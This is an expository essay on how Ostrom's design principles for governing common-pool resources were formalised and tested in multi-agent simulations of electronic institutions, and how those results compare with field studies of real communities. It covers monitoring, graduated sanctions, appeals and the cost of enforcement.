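The first term is an equal share of everything the group contributed, multiplied by *a*. The second is what the agent kept for itself, multiplied by *b*. The game is a dilemma if *a* is greater than *b* but *a*/*n* is less than *b*. The researchers used *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. In a group of six, an agent that contributes its unit gets back only a third of it. If all six contribute everything, each earns 2, and if none does, each earns 1. If five contribute and one doesn't, the five earn about 1.67 each and the free rider earns about 2.67.

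Each of the 22 agents could belong to only one of three groups at a time. Each group had a permanent head. The other agents came and went on fixed cycles, so the offices of gatekeeper and monitor kept falling vacant. In each round, the members first filled any vacancy by vote. The gatekeeper then dealt with applicants, and the members played the game. Next, the monitor could expel members that had broken the rule to contribute at least the group's average from the previous round. Finally, the members voted on the methods of admission and exclusion.

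A specification instance here consists of two methods and two office-holders. There are four combinations of methods, as in the first version of the scheme. A group of *n* agents can fill the two offices with different agents in *n*(*n* − 1) ways, which makes 4*n*² − 4*n* instances, or 360 for ten members. (This assumes that the head isn't one of the ten, since an agent may hold only one role.) The agents voted without searching through all of these. They chose officers using simple preferences, some sensible, such as a candidate's record of compliance, and some not, such as how close its name was to the voter's. They voted on the methods based on the group's average compliance and how far its headcount was from a target of six.

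All agents started with the same probability of complying. Pitt and colleagues tried starting values from 0.2 to 0.6, with ten runs of 160 rounds for each, and compared groups with elected officers to groups that agents joined at random. They report that the groups with officers became stable and reached full compliance, with every agent contributing 1.0, even from a starting value of 0.2. Total earnings were higher than in the random groups at low starting values, and they approached the theoretical maximum as the starting value rose. In a typical run from 0.5, it took about 100 rounds for every agent that wanted a group to have one.

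The paper's printed formula for contributions can't be the one its program used. As printed, an agent contributes at least the average when a random number between 0 and 1 is *greater* than its probability of compliance, and the explanation below the formula repeats this. An agent with a probability of 0.2 would then comply 80% of the time, and raising the probability would make it comply less. Since the probability rises whenever most of the group complies, groups would hover around half compliance and never reach 1.0. The program almost certainly had the inequality the right way round. In places, the text also calls the starting values probabilities of *non*-compliance, which would make reaching full compliance from 0.2 much less impressive. But groups without officers reached full compliance less often from the lower values, which makes sense only if the values are probabilities of compliance.

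### How much the copying rule explains

Agents in this simulation copy their neighbours. If at least half of a group complied in a round, the probability of compliance, *p*, rises for every member, and otherwise it falls:

```
at least half complied:    p  becomes  p + 0.05 · (1 − p)
fewer than half complied:  p  becomes  p − 0.05 · p
```

A group whose majority keeps complying therefore closes 5% of the remaining gap to full compliance in every round. An agent that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.95 after about 45 such rounds. Nothing else in the model limits the rise, so the figure of 1.0 follows from the copying rule once a majority complies. Compliant agents contribute a random amount between the last average contribution and 1, and the others contribute a random amount between 0 and that average. The expected new average is halfway between the old average and the share of agents that complied,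 so it approaches 1 when everyone keeps complying.

Copying can't account for the whole result, though, because it can spread non-compliance just as well as compliance. In a group of six that all start at 0.2, the chance that at least half comply in the first round is only about 10%. A success raises everyone's probability by 0.04 and a failure lowers it by 0.01, so the expected change is downwards. The reported runs agree with this. Random groups with copying ended in either full compliance or none, reaching full compliance about half the time from starts of 0.5 and 0.6 and much less often from lower ones. At low starting values they earned less than random groups whose agents never changed their behaviour. Something about the officers must therefore move the groups towards compliance at first, and copying then makes it complete.

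The shift towards compliance is harder to explain. The order of events may be responsible. If the program counts the compliant agents after the monitor has expelled the others, a majority of those left will have complied, and they will all become more compliant. The published description puts expulsion straight after the game but doesn't specify when the agents update. If they update before the expulsions, small groups may be the cause. In a group of two, only one agent has to comply for compliance to reach half. This happens 36% of the time when each agent has a 0.2 probability of complying, and the expected change is then upwards. Fear of expulsion isn't the cause, because an agent's probability of complying depends only on what its neighbours do, and an expelled agent comes back no more careful than it left. Nor can the monitor at first be removing agents that are less inclined to comply,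 since all the agents start the same and those that break the rule in the first round do so by chance.

The researchers tested officers with copying, copying without officers, and neither, but not officers without copying. That fourth condition could have separated the effect of the officers from the effect of copying. If expulsion alone had held compliance well above its starting value, the case for the institution would be much stronger.

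The copying rule is a crude version of Levi's idea that people comply when they believe others do. It is less plausible for an open network, where somebody could easily write an agent that never contributes, whatever the majority does. This experiment had no such agents, so it can't show whether elected officers would have kept them out.

The comparison also can't show what voting added, because the random groups lacked gatekeepers and monitors as well as votes. It doesn't distinguish an elected monitor from an appointed one, and the effect of voting by itself wasn't tested until the 2012 simulation. The members all looked at the same two numbers when they voted on methods, so a short program could have read those numbers and switched the methods without a ballot. The agents in the simulation had no real disagreement to settle, unlike the nine members with the battery, who disagreed about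 who should get the electricity.

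## Monitoring, graduated sanctions and appeals

The monitors in that simulation had only one penalty, expulsion, and an agent that contributed too little because of a fault could be expelled as easily as one that did so on purpose. Ostrom's fourth, fifth and sixth principles, on monitoring, sanctions and disputes, call for graduated penalties and a way to contest them. Pitt and colleagues formalize the three principles as a single sequence. A monitor reports a member that took too much, the report adds one to the member's count of offences, and the head sanctions the member by removing its power to demand resources. A repeated offence can bring exclusion, and a successful appeal lowers both the sanction and the count. Pitt and others later grouped these rules under retributive justice, which deals with punishing wrongdoing.

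### From a report to a sanction

The head appoints the monitor and can choose only a member, so whoever watches the battery also draws on it. The monitor has two jobs. It measures the level of the pool at regular intervals, which tells the members when to consider a different allocation method, and it observes what each member takes. When it reports that a member took too much, this axiom applies:

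```
report(Monitor, Agent, Taken, Inst) initiates offences(Agent, Inst) = N + 1 at T
    ←  pow(Monitor, report(Monitor, Agent, Taken, Inst)) = true holdsAt T
    ∧  offences(Agent, Inst) = N holdsAt T
    ∧  raMethod(Inst) = ration(Ration) holdsAt T
    ∧  allocated(Agent, Ration, Inst) = true holdsAt T
    ∧  Taken > Ration
```

If the ration is 15 units and the monitor reports that house 12 took 20, house 12's offence count rises by one. `Taken` is the figure in the monitor's message, and no condition checks it against what actually left the battery, so a misread meter can add an offence. Pitt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a completely reliable monitor. Even then, the monitor could report the same overdraw twice and give a first offender a count of two.

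The axiom also misses some offences because it counts one only if the agent's allotment equals the ration. A house that asked for 1 unit, was allotted 1 and took 40 would not be counted as an offender. Comparing `Taken` with the agent's own allotment would close this gap. The researchers describe reporting as one of the monitor's responsibilities, but the axioms permit it to report an overdraw without requiring it to, so it can overlook a friend's offences without breaking a rule.

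The head can then impose a sanction:

```
pow(Head, sanction(Head, Agent, Level, Inst)) = true holdsAt T
    ←  role_of(Head, head, Inst) = true holdsAt T
    ∧  offences(Agent, Inst) = Level holdsAt T
```

A member's sanction level must equal the number of offences it has committed, so if the head tries to give a first offender the penalty for a third offence, the attempt has no effect. This protects members better than the rules on expulsion do, because a wrongful expulsion can still take effect.

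Ostrom's fifth principle ties the penalty to the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. Under the axioms, however, the penalty depends only on the number of offences, so an overdraw of 1 unit counts the same as one that empties the battery.

### Two offences and an appeal

Suppose *a* is a member, *b* is the monitor and *c* is the head. The ration is 15, and the gatekeeper may exclude a member whose sanction reaches level 2. The first four events below come from an example by Pitt and colleagues, with numbers added. The remaining events continue the example under their axioms.

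| Time | Event | Offences | Sanction level | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | *a* demands 20 units | 0 | 0 | *c* must allocate |
| 15 | *c* allots *a* 15 | 0 | 0 | *a* may take 15 |
| 16 | *a* takes 20 | 0 | 0 | Nothing on *a*'s record |
| 17 | *b* reports *a* | 1 | 0 | *c* can sanction *a* at level 1 |
| 18 | *c* sanctions *a* | 1 | 1 | *a* can't demand |
| 25 | *c* resets the sanction | 1 | 0 | *a* can demand again |
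| 33 | *b* reports another overdraw | 2 | 0 | *c* can sanction *a* at level 2 |
| 34 | *c* sanctions *a* | 2 | 2 | *a* can't demand, and the gatekeeper may exclude it |
| 35 | *a* appeals | 2 | 2 | *c* can uphold the appeal |
| 36 | *c* upholds the appeal | 1 | 1 | The gatekeeper may no longer exclude *a* |

Pitt and colleagues write that upholding an appeal removes the sanction, but the axiom does this only for a first sanction. It lowers the sanction level by one, so when agent *a* wins an appeal against its second sanction at time 36, its level drops from 2 to 1. This puts *a* back under the level-1 sanction it had already served, and it still can't ask for electricity. A better axiom would restore the level that applied before the overturned sanction, which was 0.

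The outcome also depends on whether *a* appeals before the gatekeeper excludes it. The gatekeeper may exclude *a* from time 34, and only members have the power to appeal. If the gatekeeper had acted first, *a* would have lost that power along with its membership. If *a* had appealed first and then been excluded, the head could still have upheld the appeal, but this would have lowered two numbers without readmitting *a*. Exclusion, the heaviest penalty, is therefore also the easiest to put beyond appeal. A designer could prevent this by not permitting exclusion until the head has ruled or the time for appealing has run out.

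### The head as judge

Two maxims of Roman origin survive in English law: hear the other side, and let no one be a judge in their own case. The axioms do not follow the second maxim, because the head that imposed the sanction also decides the appeal. In Valencia, by contrast, a syndic takes no part when the water court hears a case involving his own canal.

The harm this does depends on what the appeal is about. If the monitor never errs, the facts aren't in dispute and an appellant can only plead that it didn't mean to overdraw. The head might then apply a fixed test. The researchers' 2012 simulation, for example, checks whether the monitor has reported the agent in the last 30 time steps. Any member with access to the record could check such a ruling, and a different judge would rule the same way.

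If the monitor is fallible, the appellant may claim that the meter was wrong or that the monitor lied. The head would then have to judge an officer it appointed, and with very little information, since an appeal under these axioms specifies the sanction but includes no reasons. Pitt and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller procedure would let the agent give reasons.

A designer could easily remove the conflict of interest from the rules by creating an office of arbiter, elected by the members, with the power to uphold appeals. The institution would have to fill one more office, and each appeal might take a little longer. The method of resolving disputes can already vary, with arbitration, mediation and negotiation among the options, but the published axioms cover only arbitration. Ostrom's sixth principle also includes disputes between users, such as one house accusing another of taking its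 share, but the axioms provide a procedure only for appeals against sanctions.

### Why the first penalty is small

Ostrom explains that first penalties are small because anyone can make a mistake or face an emergency. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that the guards are watching. A large fine on someone already in trouble may cause resentment and make that person less willing to comply in future. Heavier penalties are for people who keep breaking the rules.

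Ostrom describes a case from the Japanese village of Hirano, which she took from the political scientist Margaret McKean. A guard patrolling the closed commons found thirty people cutting poles, including the heads of some leading households. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. They paid their penalty as a donation to the village school instead of the usual sake. Under a rule that expelled first offenders, the village would have lost thirty people over what may have been the headman's mistake.

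These reasons don't fit the name "retributive justice" very well. A retributivist holds that wrongdoers deserve punishment for what they did. A utilitarian justifies punishment by its effects, mainly the offences it prevents, and Ostrom's reasoning is closer to this view. The utilitarian view also suits software better, since an agent with a faulty sensor doesn't deserve punishment but may overdraw again.

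Software agents don't feel resentment, so the argument from mistakes has to do most of the work for them. Suppose that a reliable house overdraws by accident in one round out of 50, that a cheat overdraws in every round, and that the monitor checks each house in one round out of ten. The monitor will report the reliable house about once in 500 rounds and the cheat about once in ten. If we ignore suspensions and appeals, two thresholds for expulsion compare as follows:

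| Expulsion after | Average time before a cheat leaves | Reliable houses expelled within 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 10 rounds | 63% |
| 4 reports | 40 rounds | 2% |

Waiting for four reports lets the cheat stay for 30 more rounds, but it keeps nearly all the reliable houses. The monitor doesn't need to know anyone's intentions, because reports against the cheat add up faster.

This works only over a limited period because, under the axioms, a member's count of offences falls only if the member wins an appeal. After 5,000 rounds, 99% of the reliable houses would have reached four reports. An institution designed to last needs a rule under which old offences expire, because without one it would eventually expel nearly everyone.

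The first penalty in the model is also heavier than it looks. An agent at level 1 can't demand anything until the head lifts the sanction, and the axioms set no time limit for that. In Castellón, a farmer who stole water paid a few pennies and took his next turn. For a household in winter, losing the battery for an evening may be worse than a fine. A closer translation of Ostrom would start with a warning or a small deduction from the next allotment.

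### Testing graduated against strict penalties

Ostrom saw graduated sanctions in communities that had lasted, which leaves open whether strict ones would have worked as well. Researchers who have tested this define "graduated" differently. The penalty can grow with the number of offences, as in the model by Pitt and colleagues, or with the seriousness of a single offence.

*Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, a theoretical paper by Iwasa and Lee, gives its main condition in its title. The condition makes sense because one well-chosen penalty could suit users who were all alike, but when users differ, a penalty heavy enough to stop the most stubborn also falls on people who would have responded to a warning. The reliable houses and the cheat are a simple example.

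Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, study the second meaning of the term. In their evolutionary model, individuals play a public good game in which they can contribute any amount, and they can punish others who contribute too little. Strict punishment hits everyone below a threshold almost equally hard, while graduated punishment increases with the shortfall. Simulations of this design gave opposite answers depending on who played with whom. After a million generations, the average level of cooperation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

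| | Graduated punishment | Strict punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals play with fixed neighbours | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Individuals meet at random | 0.82 | 0.49 |

When strictness could also evolve, its value among fixed neighbours settled at about three times its value among strangers. Cooperation reached roughly 0.89 in both cases.

This result fits poorly with Ostrom's principle, because the farmers she studied had fixed neighbours and small fines. It is more encouraging for an open network, where agents come and go and an engineer might have expected to need harsher rules. But the simulations match neither case closely. Individuals in them punish one another directly, whereas Valencia and the electronic institution leave penalties to officials, and nobody in the simulations builds up a record of offences.

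A laboratory experiment with people comes closer to the rule that Pitt and colleagues formalized. The participants shared a common-pool resource and could sanction each other. In some groups the severity of a sanction depended on the offender's history, and in others sanctions were strict from the start. The experimenters imposed the type of sanction on some groups and let others choose it, because people may regard a rule they chose as more legitimate. The results support graduated sanctions, but part of the benefit may depend on people's capacity for resentment, which software lacks.

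### Cheating that a monitor can't detect

All these sanctions presuppose that somebody can tell when a member has broken a rule. In the public good game from the earlier simulation this was easy, because everyone could see what each agent contributed and checking was free. In 2012, Pitt and Schaumeier made the game more realistic. Each agent in their version generates some of the resource but always needs more than it generates, so resources are scarce even if everybody is honest. Six amounts, each between 0 and 1, describe an agent's round:

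| Amount | Symbol | Who can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the agent | *g* | Only the agent |
| Needed | *q*, always more than *g* | Only the agent |
| Demanded from the pool | *d* | Everyone |
| Provided to the pool | *p* | Anyone who pays to measure it |
| Allocated by the head | *r* | Everyone |
| Appropriated, or taken | *r′* | Anyone who pays to measure it |

At the end of the round, the agent has what it took plus whatever it held back:

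```
R  =  r′ + (g − p)

U  =  a·q + b·(R − q)    if R is at least q
U  =  a·R − c·(q − R)    otherwise
```

*U* is the agent's utility. The coefficient *a* is the value of a unit the agent needs, *b* is the value of a surplus unit, and *c* is the harm from each unit it needs but doesn't get. Nothing carries over to the next round.

The rules require agents to provide everything available (*p* = *g*), demand no more than they need (*d* ≤ *q*), and take no more than they are allotted (*r′* ≤ *r*). A monitor can check only the third rule. For example, it can measure that a house put 0.2 units into the battery, but not whether the house had 0.4 available.

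Suppose that *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, and that in a large group one agent has 0.4 available, needs 0.7 and receives an allotment of 0.5.

| What the agent does | Provides | Takes | Ends with | Utility | Can a monitor prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys all three rules | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| Withholds 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | No |
| Takes 0.2 too much | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Yes |

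Withholding and overdrawing benefit the agent equally, and each leaves the pool 0.2 units short, so an agent that understands the rules will withhold. More monitors or higher fines for overdrawing won't change that. A sealed meter on each house's solar panels would, but an open network can't require its members to reveal that much.

Exaggerating one's need is also undetectable, though the agent gains less from it. The head gives each agent an equal share of the pool and redistributes whatever exceeds an agent's demand among the agents that are still short. An agent therefore gains nothing by inflating its demand if its share is smaller than its true need. If its share is larger, it can collect a surplus, but each surplus unit is worth only *b*.

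A trace from round 21 of one game shows how agents discover an overdraw. The head allotted 0.404 units to an agent named *p* and 0.409 to one named *g*. Agent *g* found only 0.278 left to collect, 0.131 less than its allotment, and reported that somebody had broken the rule. The report was free but couldn't identify the culprit. A paid check of *p* showed that it had taken 0.535, exactly 0.131 too much. In Valencia, the next farmer in line learns for free both that someone took too much and who it was.

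### Paying for monitoring from the pool

Each check in this game uses some of the pooled resource, and the agents subtract that amount before they share out the rest. The head has the power to increase the number of checks per round whenever an agent reports a violation. It can reduce the number only after several rounds without a report.

Pitt and Schaumeier found that this arrangement needed a limit on monitoring. When cheating was frequent enough, the agents kept increasing monitoring in response to new reports until it used up the entire pool. For example, if a pool holds 10 units, a check uses half a unit, and each round's report adds one check, then monitoring consumes everything by the twentieth round. Each increase is a reasonable response to the latest report, but the rule doesn't compare the resources another check would use with the loss it might prevent.

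The best ceiling and the best sanctions depended on how the agents behaved. The researchers concluded that a mostly compliant group would have done better to tolerate a low level of cheating than to spend resources on checks. For example, if two members out of a hundred each overdraw by 10 units, the group loses 20 units a round. If the monitor checks ten members at 3 units each, the group loses 30, even if the checks end all cheating. In the larger 2012 simulation, too, heavy monitoring exhausted the pool of a group whose members all complied.

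Stricter sanctions weren't always better for a compliant group either. One likely reason is that the members are also the suppliers. When the gatekeeper expels a house over an accidental overdraw, the pool loses the house's solar panels as well as its demand, and fewer members are left to support the monitoring. Pitt and others later wrote that excessive monitoring and over-strict sanctions can wreck a self-organising system as easily as cheating can.

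According to the description of the experiment, cheats provided less than they had available, which the monitor can't detect. But some agents must also have overdrawn, as *p* did in round 21, or the sanctions would have had nobody to punish. The description doesn't make clear how much of the cheating was of each kind, so it is hard to know how much of it the monitoring could have stopped.

People seem to handle the cost of monitoring differently from the head in Pitt and Schaumeier's game. In a laboratory study by Nicklisch and Putterman, participants had imperfect information about one another and could pay to improve it. Almost all of them bought either perfect information or none, although a partial improvement was cheaper. Only those who had paid went on to punish free riders, and the group's efficiency rose substantially when participants did pay. The head adds checks one at a time,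 which is the kind of partial improvement that almost no participants bought.

### A higher fine or a better chance of paying it

An institution that can make only a few checks might compensate with heavier fines. *I-ABM* (Balke, De Vos and Padget, 2013) simulates this choice in a market of 100 agents that buy and sell goods under contract. An agent can break a contract when it gets a better offer. The institution detects every breach but can punish only a fixed number of randomly chosen offenders per round, to represent a police force's limited capacity. The researchers combined seven capacities, from 1 to 20 punishments per round, with eight fines, from 10 to 200, and ran each of the 56 combinations 50 times, for 500 rounds each time.

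A fine of 10, which was no more than an agent gained by cheating, didn't reduce the number of breaches even when the institution had the largest capacity to punish them. A fine of 150 or 200 almost eliminated cheating when the institution punished at least three breaches per round. When it punished only one or two, raising the fine made little difference.

A rough calculation suggests why. If 30 agents cheat in a round and the institution fines one of them 200, the average cost per cheating agent is less than 7. Prices in this market move in steps of 10, so an agent gains more from even the smallest better offer than it loses to fines on average. Three fines per round raise the average cost to 20, which deters the agents with the least to gain. Once only ten agents still cheat, three fines cost each of them 60 on average. A small increase in the capacity to punish can therefore start a decline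 in cheating that speeds up without further spending.

Sousa (2010) found a similar pattern among people. In a laboratory public good game, sanctions couldn't promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and free riding often went unpunished. Small fines probably worked in Valencia and Castellón largely because farmers could easily watch each other. Easy monitoring is more important for a network to copy than the small fines.

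Balke and colleagues also found more cheating among agents that didn't look up the rules before acting, apparently because some of them broke contracts without realising it. Telling members the rules may take less effort than monitoring their behaviour, and it is fairer than fining them for breaking rules they didn't know.

Pitt and others later described their own finding about excessive enforcement as a replication of this study. In both studies, the right level of enforcement depends on the circumstances, but the failure that Pitt and Schaumeier observed can't occur in the market simulation. Its agents have unlimited money and goods and pay nothing for monitoring, so enforcement can't bankrupt them.

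## Do the principles make an institution last?

Knowing which principles an institution follows isn't enough to tell whether it will last, because enforcement can save a shared pool or exhaust it. In 2012, Pitt and colleagues put six of Ostrom's principles into one simulation and switched them on in stages. They concluded that the principles are "necessary and sufficient conditions" for an electronic institution to endure. That would mean that every institution with all the principles lasts and that none lasts if it lacks even one. The experiment and the evidence from real fisheries, forests and canals support a much weaker claim.

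### The simulated reservoir

The simulation has 120 agents, of which 100 are members of a single institution and 20 are outsiders. They draw on a pool that starts full, at 10,000 units. Unlike the agents in the public good games, they contribute nothing to it. The pool refills at every step from a source they don't control, as a reservoir does from rain, and the refill rate changes every 50 steps. A low rate is at most 3,500 units per step, a moderate rate is at most 4,500, and a high rate is above 4,500.

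Each member asks for about 50 units in nine steps out of ten, so total demand is about 4,500 units per step. A moderate refill at most meets this demand, and a low one falls at least 1,000 units short. The researchers chose the refill rates to avoid both constant plenty and constant crisis, so that members who shared carefully through the lean periods would have enough in the long run.

A run lasts 500 steps, but the institution ends early if the pool falls below zero or no members remain. The researchers ran each setting 100 times. In every setting, half the outsiders take from the pool without a right to it. In some settings, half the members are also non-compliant, meaning they may take up to 20% more than their allotment. One group of settings adds accidents, where 5% of the members take more or less than they intended.

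| Principle | When it is off | When it is on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | (Always on) | The monitor checks 10% or 1% of outsiders per step, at 5 units per check, and the institution removes any it catches |
| 2. Allocation | Members help themselves | The head allocates by queue or by ration |
| 3. Voting | An outside authority chooses the queue or the ration every 50 steps | Members vote on the method at every step |
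| 4. Monitoring | Nobody checks members | The monitor checks 10% or 1% of members per step, at 50 units per check |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | The first report leads to expulsion | The first three offences bring suspensions of 5, 10 and 15 steps, and the next brings expulsion |
| 6. Appeals | Sanctions are final | The head lifts a sanction if the member has had no other report in the previous 30 steps |

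### Results as the principles accumulate

The researchers measured efficiency as the total the agents took during a run. Given the average demand and refill, the agents could have taken at most about 2,002,000 units.

| Members | Principles in force | Total use (thousands of units) | What happened to the institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compliant | 1 | 597 | All ended at around step 140 |
| | 1 (light checks) and 2 | 602 | All ended at around step 140 |
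| | 1 and 2 | 780 | A fifth lasted more than twice as long |
| | 1 to 3 | 1,993 | All lasted |
| Half non-compliant, with accidents | 1 to 3 | 765 | Four-fifths ended before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 |
| | 1 to 4 | 1,000 | Very few ran out, but they expelled far more than 50 members |
| | 1 to 5 | 1,537 | None ran out |
| | 1 to 6 | 1,581 | Very few ran out, and more members stayed |
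| All compliant | 1 to 3 | 1,987 | All lasted |
| | 1 to 4, light monitoring | 1,829 | Very few ran out |
| | 1 to 4, heavy monitoring | 405 | All ended before step 150 |
| Half non-compliant, no accidents | 1 to 3 | 606 | All ended before step 160 |
| | 1 to 4, light monitoring | 734 | Almost 95% ended before step 175, the rest before step 410 |
| | 1 to 4, heavy monitoring | 1,306 | 30% ended before step 175, and no more after that |

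Total use depends mostly on how long an institution survives. With Principle 1 alone, the agents took about 4,260 units per step until the pool ran out. With Principles 1 to 3, they took slightly less per step, about 3,990 units, but could continue for all 500 steps.

When half the members are non-compliant, monitoring saves the pool largely by shrinking the group. A cheat that takes 20% too much uses about 54 units per step, made up of the 45 it would have been allowed and 9 it steals. Expelling it therefore cuts lawful use by five times as much as it cuts theft. Under Principles 1 to 4, total use came to about 2,000 units per step, roughly what 44 members would take if the head met all their demands. A group that small hardly needs to ration, even when the refill is low. Pitt and colleagues also wanted the institution to keep its members, which strict expulsion failed to do.

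Graduated sanctions kept many more members, partly because the agents were designed so that a member returning from a suspension can become more compliant. A member expelled for its first offence gets no such chance. Graduated sanctions would only delay the expulsion of an agent whose owner had programmed it never to reform.

With appeals, institutions kept still more members, but a few pools ran out. The head can't tell an accident from a theft, so it judges each appeal by the member's recent record. A cheat therefore wins its appeal the first time the monitor catches it. Pitt and colleagues explain that such misjudgements affect how willing a member is to change its behaviour.

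With half the members non-compliant and only Principles 1 to 3 in force, total use was 765,000 units with accidents and 606,000 without them, and a fifth of the institutions with accidents outlived every institution without them. This is odd, because accidents ought to make matters worse, and the researchers don't explain it. They also don't report how much the runs varied, so the 3% gain from adding appeals may mean little.

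### How checks ruined an honest group

Heavy monitoring cut the total use of a fully compliant group from 1,987,000 units to 405,000. The monitor makes ten checks per step at 50 units each, which uses 500 units of a usable supply that averages about 4,000. The group could have covered this by setting 500 units aside each step, which would have lowered a typical ration from about 44 units to 39.

The way the head calculates the ration probably explains the collapse. The head divides the whole pool by the number of demands, and monitoring draws on the pool only afterwards. When supplies are short, the members take nearly everything, and monitoring then pushes the pool below zero, which ends the institution. Light monitoring uses only 50 units, and what the members leave could usually cover that. In the public good game where monitoring also used resources, the agents subtracted that amount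 before they shared out the rest.

(This explanation assumes that the program tests whether the pool is empty before it adds the refill. The printed algorithm adds the refill first, but in that order honest members, who never take more than the head allots, could hardly ever exhaust the pool. The researchers report that they did, so the printed order is probably a slip.)

*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of formal models, concludes that frequent monitoring lets a community use milder sanctions. The simulation also includes a budget, so an institution that pays for monitoring out of the pool has to reserve the money before it divides the rest.

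### Voting or speed

Adding the vote gave the largest gain in the experiment. It raised total use in a compliant group from 780,000 units to 1,993,000, within half a per cent of the maximum. But members voted at every step, while the outside authority they replaced reconsidered its choice only every 50 steps. The refill rate also changed every 50 steps, so a bad choice by the authority could last for a whole lean period.

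The members and the authority both favoured the queue when the pool was plentiful, typically above 7,500 units, and the ration otherwise. Suppose the pool is full at step 100, when the refill drops to 4,250 units per step. The members want 4,500, so the pool loses 250 units per step. It falls to 7,500 at step 110 and would be empty by step 140, which is about when the failing institutions collapsed. Members who vote at every step can switch to the ration soon after step 110, but an authority that chose the queue at step 100, when the pool was full, can't switch until step 150.

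Two more runs would separate the effect of voting from the effect of deciding more often. In one, the authority would decide at every step, and in the other, the members would vote only every 50 steps. If the authority did as well as the voters when it decided at every step, the gain would come from checking the resource level often. The simulation also assumes that voting uses no resources, although Pitt and colleagues recognise that calling a vote could use many.

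Speed may be an advantage of self-government in a village. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, point out that local users have first-hand information about their resource that is easy for them to get, which helps them adjust the rules when conditions change. A distant ministry may hear of a drought weeks later. In a computer network, an outside authority can often read the level of the pool as quickly as the members can. Even where it can't, an unelected local officer could react just as fast as the members.

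### Were the six principles necessary and sufficient?

An experimenter would test whether voting is necessary by removing it from the full set and leaving the other five principles on. Pitt and colleagues always added the principles in order, so no run combines an outside authority with monitoring, sanctions and appeals. In their algorithm, the choice of method matters only when the head allocates, and sanctions and appeals operate only when monitoring is on. These dependencies leave 15 meaningful combinations that include Principle 1, of which they tested six.

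Some of the results contradict the claim that the principles are necessary. Groups whose members complied lasted with only three principles, and heavy monitoring destroyed these groups. The researchers acknowledge in their evaluation of the experiment that Principles 1 to 3 are sufficient if members obey the rules and that the other three become necessary if they don't. Their abstract and conclusion omit this condition. Even when members didn't comply, appeals (Principle 6) weren't necessary to protect the pool, since no institution with Principles 1 to 5 depleted it.

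Even all six principles together were not strictly sufficient, because a few institutions that had them still exhausted their pools. The other institutions survived a fairly gentle test. No agent tried to take 4,000 units at once, and cheats took at most a fifth more than they should have. Cheats could also reform after a suspension, and the pools were refilled adequately in the long run.

Two of Ostrom's eight principles weren't tested. The seventh, that outside governments leave the institution alone, held automatically because the model has no outside government. The eighth concerns layers of institutions, and the model has only one layer. If an institution can last for 500 steps with one layer, more layers aren't necessary in that setting.

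The efficiency measure seems to count stolen units the same as allotted ones, but this is less of a problem than it first appears. If half the members each take 20% too much, theft adds only about 10% to the total taken. Theft would also add the most where nobody monitors the members, so excluding it would probably make the benefit of the later principles look larger.

The useful result for engineers is that an institution which changes its method quickly when supplies fall and gives offenders a chance to reform can outlast one that does neither. The simulated institution could not determine how much checking its members needed, which Pitt and colleagues leave for future work.

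### What happens in real communities

A fair test of Ostrom's list needs cases other than her own, including failures. Cox and colleagues collected 91 studies that had evaluated the principles, directly or indirectly, since 1990. From these they coded 77 cases, recording whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which principles it met. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals differ from row to row.

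| Principle | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1B. Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2A. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2B. Users' benefits match what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4A. Somebody monitors | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
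| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Governments respect the right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Several layers of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Successful communities met each principle more often than failed ones did. But for each principle, some communities that met it still failed, so no principle is sufficient by itself. The only principle that every successful community met was that rules fit local conditions. Six communities succeeded even though most users had no say in the rules, and seven failed even though most users did have a say. Cox and colleagues therefore recommend a "probabilistic, rather than deterministic" reading of the principles.

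The two principles that best distinguish successful institutions from failed ones are accountable monitors and a balance between what users give and take. Pitt and colleagues left out the balance when they restated Ostrom's list. The omission makes little difference in a reservoir to which nobody contributes, but it would matter in an electricity pool, where one house might supply most of the power and another none.

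Associations like these can mislead about causes. Agrawal and Chhatre, whose work the review discusses, studied 95 communities that managed forests in India and found guards more often where the forest was in *worse* condition. They concluded that villagers hire guards because their forest is deteriorating. A reader could also wrongly credit monitors and courts for a community's success when the community has them because it is prosperous enough to afford them. The reviewers also relied on the original researchers' accounts, and 60 of the 91 studies explicitly set out to evaluate Ostrom's list, so those researchers knew what to look for.

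### Which combinations work

In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) reanalysed 69 of these cases to see how the principles work together. Their definition of success was stricter: a community had to avoid serious conflict and distrust as well as damage to the resource. By this standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed. The successful cases met an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, while the failed cases met 4.3.

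They also used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of principles that reliably accompanied success. This method treats each condition as present or absent and searches for the smallest combinations that account for an outcome. It needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. Among these, successful fisheries met all eleven principles. For irrigation systems and forests, two combinations accompanied success. One included every principle except layers of organisation, and the other included every principle except a say in the rules.

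The second route suggests that a community can last without letting most users change its rules, provided that it meets the ten other conditions. But the evidence for any particular route is thin. The combinations changed when Baggio and colleagues filled in the missing information, first by assuming that every unreported principle was absent and then that it was present. Their measure of success, detailed in a companion paper, takes account of collective-choice arrangements and equity among users, so part of the link between participation and success may be true by definition.

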